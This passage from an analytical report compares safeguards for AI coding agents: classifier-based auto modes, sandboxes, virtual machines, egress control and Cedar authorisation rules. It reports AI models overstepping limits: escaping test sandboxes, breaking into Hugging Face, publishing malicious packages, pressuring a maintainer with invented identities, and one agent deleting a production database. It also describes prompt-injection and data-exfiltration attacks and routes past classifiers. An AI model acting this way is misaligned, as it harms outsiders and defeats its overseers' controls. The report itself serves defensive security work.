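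| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 out-of-scope actions on the same tasks | Missed 54%; blocked 37% of safe actions |

The 17 per cent comes from cases in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. It is probably the most realistic of the company's miss rates, but the sample is small. Nine misses out of 52 is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the shared history.

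Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave a set of successful attacks to Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never received. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. The final miss rate of 7 per cent covers both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the rate on new attacks could be higher. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic.

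Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average without such checks. The Codex results are better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts with full access and 5.83 per cent under Auto-review, a reduction of roughly two thirds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

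Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August. It worked in three or four of every five runs, though the samples were very small. The result showing no successes in 720 attempts had been published less than three weeks earlier. That result covers only the 72 scenarios tested, and Rehberger used a different one.

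The comparison of production sessions is the only one in the table that measures harm in ordinary use. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval, there was harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

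These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how many sessions of each kind the system flagged. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so people using it may already have been working closer to production databases. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't establish how much.

### Why an independent test found 81 per cent

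Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests like those an engineer might make in a hurry, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The tasks were cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old code branches or stored files. Near each permitted target were similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone, for example because they belonged to a colleague. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 would have affected a forbidden target. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

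The classifier never checked 51 of the 115. In the experiment, lists of jobs and stored objects were in files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list directly, and Claude Code approves edits inside a project without consulting the classifier. The agent was using the tool that worked, not trying to evade the check. The exemption makes sense for source code, where someone can reverse a bad edit before it causes harm, but much less sense for files that control a live system, as configuration files often do.

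Even when those edits are excluded, the classifier passed 64 of the 91 forbidden actions it reviewed, or 70.3 per cent. It was stricter about production systems, but did not separate forbidden actions from permitted ones very well. Across all actions, the share of forbidden ones it passed fell from 88 to 75 per cent for production targets, while the share of permitted ones it blocked rose from 9 to 35 per cent. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8 per cent, from 29.7 per cent for the same model without permission checks.

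Ji and colleagues stress that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also used a model to label the actions, though a human checker agreed with its labels on 44 of 50.

A further problem with the 81 per cent is that the answer key seems to rely on rules the requests don't state. Ji and colleagues describe the correct answers as a mechanical application of the limits stated in each request. But when Yang and colleagues reran the tasks on three products, they recorded 143 out-of-scope actions, of which 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, one request asked for the deletion of stale files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, and the answer key allowed only the user's own. A careful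 human reviewer with the same information might well have approved deleting other people's files too.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the missing rule, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to Alex and to the login component. They ran each product's checker on the same actions again, without executing the actions.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rule added | Safe actions blocked, original request | Safe actions blocked, rule added |
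|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers had not simply become stricter. Using a more capable model had no such effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger checker. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Opus refused to carry out the second stage of the review and the harness treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set, up from 23.

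Stating the rules helped the agents themselves even more. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user may forget a condition or get one wrong, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial rules or attackers. Still, on this evidence, a firm that wants better automatic approval should write down what the agent may touch in each task before it pays for a stronger classifier.

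Some of the remaining errors follow from the products' designs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears only in the output of an earlier search. When Yang and colleagues ran a standard procedure with nine models and explicit rules, adding tool outputs cut the share of such cancellations that were missed from 60 to 4 per cent. Anthropic removes those outputs to keep hostile text away from its classifier, which improves protection against prompt injection but makes honest mistakes harder to catch. Codex's reviewer reads shortened tool outputs, but it weighs authorisation against risk. In one run with the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk, usually because it judged the damage to be limited or reversible.

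### Whether a person still has to decide

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but the comparison is with an average user clicking through prompts. In March the company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. In August, when it made auto mode the default for several plans, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

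When auto mode first appeared, Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, was unconvinced by defences that rely on AI, "since they're non-deterministic by nature" (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also pointed out that auto mode let the agent install software packages listed in a project's files, so it gave no protection if an attacker had tampered with one of them.

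The study of testers changed part of Willison's view. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepted that a classifier is better than asking people to approve actions all day. He also noted that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Rehberger's attack appeared less than three weeks later.

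Yang and colleagues' results show the non-determinism in Claude Code's checker, which judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A compliance officer who sees the classifier block an action in one test can't assume it will block the same action next time. This supports Willison's other proposal, which is to keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm. It doesn't support going back to approval prompts, because human reviewers are inconsistent too.

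Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot take over the decision. They say that a user's request is often imprecise, and that some of the missing information is only in the user's head, where even a more capable model could not find it. A model that guards another model is also open to the same attacks. If a person states a limit directly, no guesswork is needed. Wang and colleagues add that the industry has reached the same conclusion, because none of the 21 products they surveyed used a model to check actions against the user's intent.

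The last point is now largely out of date. The survey covers the situation in April 2026, when auto mode was already available and Auto-review was released at around the same time. Under auto mode's rules, the classifier must decide whether the user authorised the action, and auto mode is now Claude Code's default. The argument about attacks is stronger, but Anthropic's design partly addresses it by keeping web pages and files away from the classifier. An attacker therefore has to act through the agent's commands, which is harder though evidently possible.

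Their argument about missing information has held up best, and Yang and colleagues' experiment supports it. Stronger models couldn't supply a rule that nobody had stated, while one sentence from a person who knew the rule prevented most of the errors. But stating a rule is different from clicking "approve". Wang and colleagues themselves consider runtime approval broken as it now works, and suggest that software should look for ambiguities in a task and ask about them before work begins. Users' readiness to reject plans suggests that they may pay attention at that stage.

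So the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A person needs to set the scope of the task, but the evidence gives little reason to have that person approve each of the hundred commands that follow. If a firm wants a human to judge a few actions, such as payments or publishing code, it can set ask rules for them in Claude Code. These rules always produce a prompt, even in auto mode, and the classifier can't approve the action instead.

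### What either check can guarantee

A permission prompt does well on the first test for a security boundary, which is that enforcement happens outside the model and beyond the agent's reach. The harness pauses regardless of what the model has read, and a person decides whether to approve the action. This protection requires that the agent cannot answer the prompt itself. Auto mode's default rules forbid an agent to send keystrokes to its own Claude Code window, which suggests that some agents can. With a classifier, the harness still enforces the verdict, but the verdict comes from another language model that reads, among other things, commands the agent wrote. The classifier is separate from the agent, but an attacker who influences those commands can still influence part of its input.

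Users can easily loosen both checks in an ordinary installation. They can press a keyboard shortcut to change the permission mode during a session, and some prompts let them approve the command and switch to auto mode in one step.

Neither kind of approval covers everything an agent can do. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, and Auto-review doesn't check anything the sandbox already permits. Manual mode requires approval for more actions, but approving a command also means accepting whatever the program does once it is running. If a user or a classifier lets the agent run a test suite containing code that copies customer records elsewhere, the copying won't prompt a second review unless some other control intervenes.

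Crosley reports that Anthropic responded to Rehberger's attack by describing auto mode as best-effort protection and saying that the real boundary is isolation with egress control, which limits where data may be sent. OpenAI likewise tells customers to use Auto-review alongside good sandbox design and monitoring. Anthropic did strengthen its classifier after Apollo's tests, but customers have no promise that it will treat each new bypass as a security flaw.

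A firm can therefore rely on a prompt to hold back a matching action until someone answers, provided that the agent can't answer for itself, but the answer may be wrong. A classifier should reduce the number of dangerous actions over many attempts, but it can't be relied on to stop any particular one, and published miss rates range from 5.7 to 81 per cent depending on the actions tested. For commands that must never run, Anthropic directs organisations to use deny rules in managed settings, which neither the classifier nor the user's wishes can override. A script can still get around these rules, as it can with a locked rule against deleting files.

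## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

Isolation restricts a program while it runs, whatever command started it. The operating system or a virtual machine controls which files the program can open and which network addresses it can contact. The same limits apply to any program it starts, so code hidden in a test suite can't send customer records to an unapproved server, even if nobody suspected the code.

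Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both file access and outbound network access (egress control). An agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read. An agent that can change any file can alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### Three strengths of isolation

Anthropic isolates its three main agent products differently because their users have different needs and vary in how well they can judge a risky command.

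| | Server-side container (claude.ai) | Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent's code can reach** | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | Files on the user's machine for reading, the project folder for writing, approved network addresses | Folders that the user has shared, approved network addresses |
| **What can grant an exception during a session** | Nothing on the user's side | A process outside the sandbox, for instance after the user clicks "approve" | Nothing, in the original design |
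| **What survives full control of the inside** | gVisor and the limits on the host servers | Nothing on the machine, if the agent becomes its administrator | Two of six mechanisms |

The two-of-six figure is Anthropic's own. The other entries in the bottom row follow from how the products work.

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that handles a program's requests to the operating system so that the program never deals directly with the host's kernel. Because none of this code runs on the user's computer, Anthropic's main concern is to keep customers' code away from its own systems and from other customers. The drawback is that the agent can't work on the user's own files and has no lasting workspace, since the container's files last only for the session. Claude can also call connectors, which link it to outside services,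 and the container does not limit what those services do on Claude's behalf.

Claude Code's sandbox relies on operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can read widely by default but can write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access until someone allows a destination. A proxy outside the sandbox relays their traffic and checks each destination. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, because the agent can work within the limits without asking. Since commands can read files outside the project folder, the network limit is the main protection for secrets elsewhere on the machine, unless the user also blocks the folders that contain them.

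A process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without it. Sandboxed commands also share a kernel with everything else on the machine. If one of them exploited a kernel flaw to gain administrator access, only limits enforced elsewhere, such as the company's firewall, would remain.

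A limit also has to be in place before any untrusted code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed material from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest case, opening the project was enough to run an attacker's code. Claude Code now waits to read such a project's settings until the user has agreed to trust it.

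Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge shell commands. Anthropic argues that administrators should set an absolute, always-on boundary when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel and file system. The code can reach only the folders the user has shared and Claude's configuration folder, while the user's passwords and keys stay in the host computer's store. A shared folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

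In the first version, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, so no component could authorize an exception. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms in this design. Two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an agent took full control of everything inside the virtual machine. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection.

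Anthropic later changed the design because the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The harness now runs on the host, and only the code the agent executes stays inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts that code. It also moved local connectors to the host, partly because some need to work with programs there. These connectors run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't contain them. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. A firm that approves Cowork because of its virtual machine still has to review every local connector separately.

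### Codex's two settings

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls Codex's access setting the "sandbox mode" and its approval setting the "approval policy". Users can combine the two settings freely.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | The agent can read files and can't request anything more |
| Workspace-write | On request (the usual preset) | The agent edits files and runs commands in the project folder, and asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
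| Workspace-write | Ask for untrusted commands | The agent edits files in the project folder but asks before running commands not known to be safe |
| Workspace-write | Never ask | The agent works within the project folder without interrupting anyone |
| Full access | Never ask | No sandbox and no approvals |

"Never ask" appears in both the strictest and the loosest rows, so the number of approval prompts is a poor guide to how much an agent can do. Turning prompts off while leaving the sandbox on keeps the agent within the sandbox's limits, whereas the usual preset lets it go beyond them when a user approves a request. An unattended agent in a firm would usually be safer with prompts off and the sandbox on than with a prompt that a busy employee might approve. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and OpenAI advises against it.

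OpenAI suggests full access only when Codex runs inside a container that already provides isolation. The container is then the sole boundary. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted code.

The network settings are easy to get wrong. Commands have no network access by default. A user can turn it on, but the separate feature that restricts access to listed domains is also off by default, so turning on the network alone gives the agent's commands unrestricted outbound access. If the restriction is on but no domains are listed, commands cannot reach any outside destination. OpenAI says its check on domain names reduces the risk from one known way of bypassing the list but does not eliminate it, and advises firms that face this threat to restrict outbound traffic at a lower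 level too.

In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, each task starts with a set-up phase that has network access and any passwords or keys the project needs. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts work, so a hostile instruction can't make the agent leak them. The agent then runs offline unless the customer has allowed internet access.

### When data leaves by a permitted route

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher played the attacker. The researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like an ordinary request for help, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt listed routine set-up steps but also told the agent to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. The agent sent the details in 24 of Anthropic's 25 trials of the prompt.

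The result is much worse than the injection rates in Anthropic's published tests because the user typed the instruction. Training and classifiers are meant to separate what the user wants from instructions in a document or web page, so they had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. In its view, only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the agent away from the file with the login details or by blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose. In Claude Code, though, both protections depend on how the user or employer has configured the sandbox, which is off by default.

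Egress controls can still let data out, as an outside researcher's report about Cowork showed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of approved domains included them. An attacker could plant a file in the user's shared folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Following those instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Anthropic commented that the sandbox had "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

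Anthropic now regards each entry on its list of approved domains as permission to use every function the domain offers. It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but approving its own servers so that Claude could run had also approved file uploads to anyone's account. Similarly, if a hospital approves a file-sharing service so that its agent can fetch supplier documents, and the service also accepts uploads from any account, the agent can send patient records there.

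Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic's servers without the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. This probably makes it one of the weaker limits, since an agent with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with it. But it does close the route the attack used, which didn't require that control.

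Anthropic also concludes that mature isolation software deserves more trust than a filter a firm writes itself. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and gVisor held up in all of Anthropic's products. The component that failed was a proxy Anthropic had written. Mature tools have survived years of attacks, while a firm's own filter may never have faced a serious one.

### NVIDIA's workspace and OpenShell

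NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes Secure Agent Workspace, a design for large organisations. Agents run in company-managed virtual machines, and unattended agents are not approved for use on employees' laptops. Employees sign in through the company's login system. The network around the workspace blocks every destination not on an approved list, and a person reviews changes before the agent writes them to a system of record, such as a bank's customer accounts.

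Those controls make up Phase I. Phase II adds a sandbox within the virtual machine, a proxy that holds credentials for the agent, and cryptographically signed policies, so that software can detect if someone has altered them. NVIDIA also wants customers to publish a data classification policy before they turn on autonomous agents.

NVIDIA identifies which controls would still work at each of four levels of compromise. If a prompt injection has misled the agent, Phase I still provides the network list, human review of changes and audit logs. Phase II adds the sandbox, the credential proxy and a policy check on each call. If an attacker has exploited a flaw inside the agent's own process, limits on that process also help.

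If the attacker has full control of the virtual machine's operating system, the remaining Phase I controls mostly help the company detect and end the attack. The company can watch for unusual traffic, stop the machine with a kill switch, rebuild it from a clean image and revoke the employee's login. In Phase II, the signatures still protect the policies from tampering. The credentials also stay out of reach if the company hosts the proxy outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's design includes that option for regulated customers, and a bank should check that it is in use, because an attacker who controls the machine could also compromise a proxy inside it. The fourth level is a compromise of the hypervisor, which NVIDIA leaves to the virtual machine provider to handle.

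The Phase II sandbox can be OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents. As NVIDIA describes it, the kernel enforces each sandbox's limits on file and network access, and a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks every outgoing request. The agent holds only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones after a request passes its checks. A gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes together.

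For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can allow requests to read from a service but block requests to write to it. This partly solves the problem with approved domains. The hospital in the earlier example could let its agent download supplier documents but not upload anything. Blocking writes would help less in a case like Cowork's, where the product itself has to send data to the same servers, so the proxy also has to check whose account the data is going to.

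OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's limits. If the permissions don't, the prover identifies an action that would exceed those limits. This partly meets Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse a security mechanism completely. But the prover analyses only a model of the permissions, so a bug in the supervisor could still let through a forbidden request. Anthropic's rule about new components implies that the supervisor deserves more suspicion than the kernel features beneath it.

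According to NVIDIA, OpenShell fixes its limits on files and processes when it creates a sandbox, while operators can change its network rules as the agent works. Operators can therefore allow access to another service if a task turns out to need it, but a network policy reviewed at the start of a task may have changed by the end.

### What isolation costs

A sandbox in the operating system adds little delay, whereas a virtual machine has to start up before the agent can use it. For a regulated firm, reduced visibility may be a bigger drawback than the delay. Many firms install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contains Claude also keeps the software out, so it can detect the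 virtual machine only as a single opaque process.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. It advises anyone building a similar product to plan early for the lack of live monitoring. A firm whose compliance depends on monitoring every computer could find the more strongly isolated product harder to approve than the less isolated one.

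NVIDIA runs the detection software inside the workspace's virtual machine so that it can monitor activity there. An attacker who controls the machine may be able to disable the software or feed it false information, so NVIDIA also collects logs from outside the virtual machine. Codex can export records of approvals and tool results to a firm's own monitoring system, but this protection is also off by default.

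### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had given the models hacking tasks and removed safeguards that normally apply to customers, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do anything similar. They are better evidence about isolation, which failed to protect outsiders for a different reason at each organisation.

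#### A misconfigured boundary

In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet. The environments belonged to an outside partner, Irregular, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which models gained access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

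Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the incidents. Anthropic's review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed until August and which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been told that nothing was real. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, for disregarding evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the malicious package incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In one of the original incidents, a model stopped by itself after realising that its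 target was real, but in most replays it continued.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Better-behaved models would have reduced the harm, and other checks might have too. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

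Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the isolation before every evaluation. Partners should also monitor each run in real time and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say that it has no access, because if that claim is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

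An ordinary firm can adopt the isolation check with little effort. Before an agent starts work, someone can try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. Reading the settings page is not enough, because it shows only what the administrator intended to block.

#### A broken boundary

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The environment had no direct internet access, but models could install software packages through an internal service that fetched the packages from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

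Anderson's reasoning about operating systems applies here. The package service was part of the boundary because it could reach the internet on behalf of programs that could not, so it needed to be as trustworthy as the sandbox. Like Cowork's link to Anthropic's servers, it was an exception that the system needed to be useful. Cowork's approved route was misused without exploiting a flaw, whereas OpenAI's models had to exploit one.

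OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how long a broken boundary can go unrepaired. An agent first obtained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed such access in late May. The people who responded to a package service outage in early July did not know what this access implied. They closed one known route and rebuilt the service, but agents had internet access again by 8 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days, and OpenAI's own alert came only on 19 July.

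OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but, as Anderson warned, this did not make it secure. With the company's new network controls, compromising any single service should not give access to the internet. OpenAI is also building stronger sandboxes and now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests of this kind. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

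Controls on behaviour mattered here too. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. Such controls can't guarantee that a model won't attack, but fewer attempts give a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw fewer chances to fail, and give staff more time to find the flaw first.

#### A boundary that allowed too much

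AISI's sandbox used virtual machines to separate the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents used this access to target real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

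In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close, and that avoiding harm in those cases depended on human vigilance because there was no technical barrier.

The sandbox protected AISI from the agents but did not protect outsiders. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

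AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cybersecurity tests. Internet access used to be the default, but staff will now have to justify it each time. The agents never needed to escape their virtual machine, so a stronger one would have made no difference.

Anthropic disclosed further cases in October, this time from internal use as well as tests. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude had, among other things, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. An insurer whose agent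 has to file forms on other organisations' websites can't do the same. A list of approved domains would let the agent reach the right site but wouldn't stop it from submitting the wrong form there.

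## Limits enforced by the system the agent acts on

The system that receives a form or payment request can refuse it, and it usually has more information about the request than a network filter does. A proxy between an agent and a bank can check a request's destination. The bank's payment system also has the requester's identity, the account to be debited, the payee and the amount. A check by the receiving system is called authorisation at the affected resource, and it works the same way wherever the agent runs and whatever harness it uses.

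OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In one of its examples, text in a code repository tells a coding agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's own rules should block those changes, and the agent's permissions should let it propose a fix but not merge it.

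### A credential broader than the task

A system can enforce limits that depend on who is asking only if the credential it receives is specific enough. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and customer records. Two people directly involved wrote about it: Crane, the company's founder, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, an employee of the database host Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

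The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is separate from the live system. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required an API token, which software uses in place of a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, so Railway accepted the request and immediately deleted the live data. Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not stop the agent, just as the code freeze had not at Replit.

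The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Both may be partly right. Apart from a login system meant for third-party apps, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any that allow domain changes but forbid deletion. A token confined to staging would therefore have saved the database, but one for the production environment might not have.

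Railway also waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through the dashboard, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. The safeguard therefore failed the test that a control must cover every route to the action it limits. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. An agent with a broad token can still order a deletion, but the customer now has 48 hours to undo it.

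### From a person's request to a short-lived credential

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay twelve approved invoices. OpenAI recommends giving the agent its own identity, so that it doesn't inherit everything the clerk's login allows, and recording which person it is working for.

The clerk signs in through the company's usual login system, and the server running the agent proves its identity separately. An identity service then issues a task token that names the clerk and the agent and states the job's purpose and limits. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that allows only one kind of action on one system, in this case paying invoices. OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of the text the model reads, so that a prompt injection can't get the model to repeat them. A forgotten copy of the short-lived credential would do less damage than PocketOS's token,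 because it would probably have expired before another agent found it.

When the agent requests a payment, the payment system sends the details to a policy engine, software outside the model that permits or denies each request by fixed rules. The engine checks who is acting, the requested action, its target, and the context, such as the amount and the person behind the request. The payment system then carries out or refuses the payment based on the engine's decision.

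Either way, it should log the result. OpenAI says the record needs to include the person who started the work, the agent and its task, the action and its destination, any approvals, the engine's decision, and what changed as a result. An investigator can then tell a blocked attempt from a completed payment. Stopping an agent in an emergency takes two steps, because ending its task may leave a credential valid, and revoking the credential doesn't halt work already under way.

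### A rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for writing such rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed it and now applies it to agents. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule can refer both to the details of a tool call and to the login token that comes with it. For the firm's invoices, two rules in the style of Cedar might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
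  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in SupplierGroup::"approved"
)
when {
  context.actingFor in Team::"accounts" &&
  context.amount <= 5000
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.daysSinceBankChange < 30 };
```

The permit rule lets the invoice agent pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 dollars when it is working for someone in accounts. The forbid rule blocks payment to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days, because fraudsters often try to redirect payments by supplying new details. The rules would apply to two example requests as follows.

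| | Paper supplier | Cleaning company |
|---|---|---|
| **On the approved list** | Yes | Yes |
| **Person the agent acts for** | Clerk in accounts | Clerk in accounts |
| **Amount** | 1,200 dollars | 1,200 dollars |
| **Days since bank details changed** | 400 | 2 |
| **Permit rule** | Applies | Applies |
| **Forbid rule** | Does not apply | Applies |
| **Decision** | Allow | Deny |

Cedar denies the cleaning company's payment because a single matching forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. If a supplier isn't on the approved list, no permit rule applies and Cedar denies the request by default.

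According to Cedar's documentation, the engine skips any rule that it can't evaluate. Suppose the supplier database is down and the request to pay the cleaning company arrives without the number of days since its bank details changed. The forbid rule produces an error, so Cedar ignores it and the permit rule allows the payment. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so the firm can program its payment system to refuse whenever a rule has failed. It could also move the condition about bank details into the permit rule, where an error would leave the request without permission. Either way, the firm should test the setup by removing a field and checking that the payment fails.

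To apply these rules, the payment system should take the clerk's identity from the signed token and the date of the bank change from the firm's own records. If the agent supplied these facts, they would be unverified, and a prompt injection could change them. The agent can supply the amount, because the system pays exactly that amount and misstating it would not help the agent get around the rules.

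### Turning written instructions into rules

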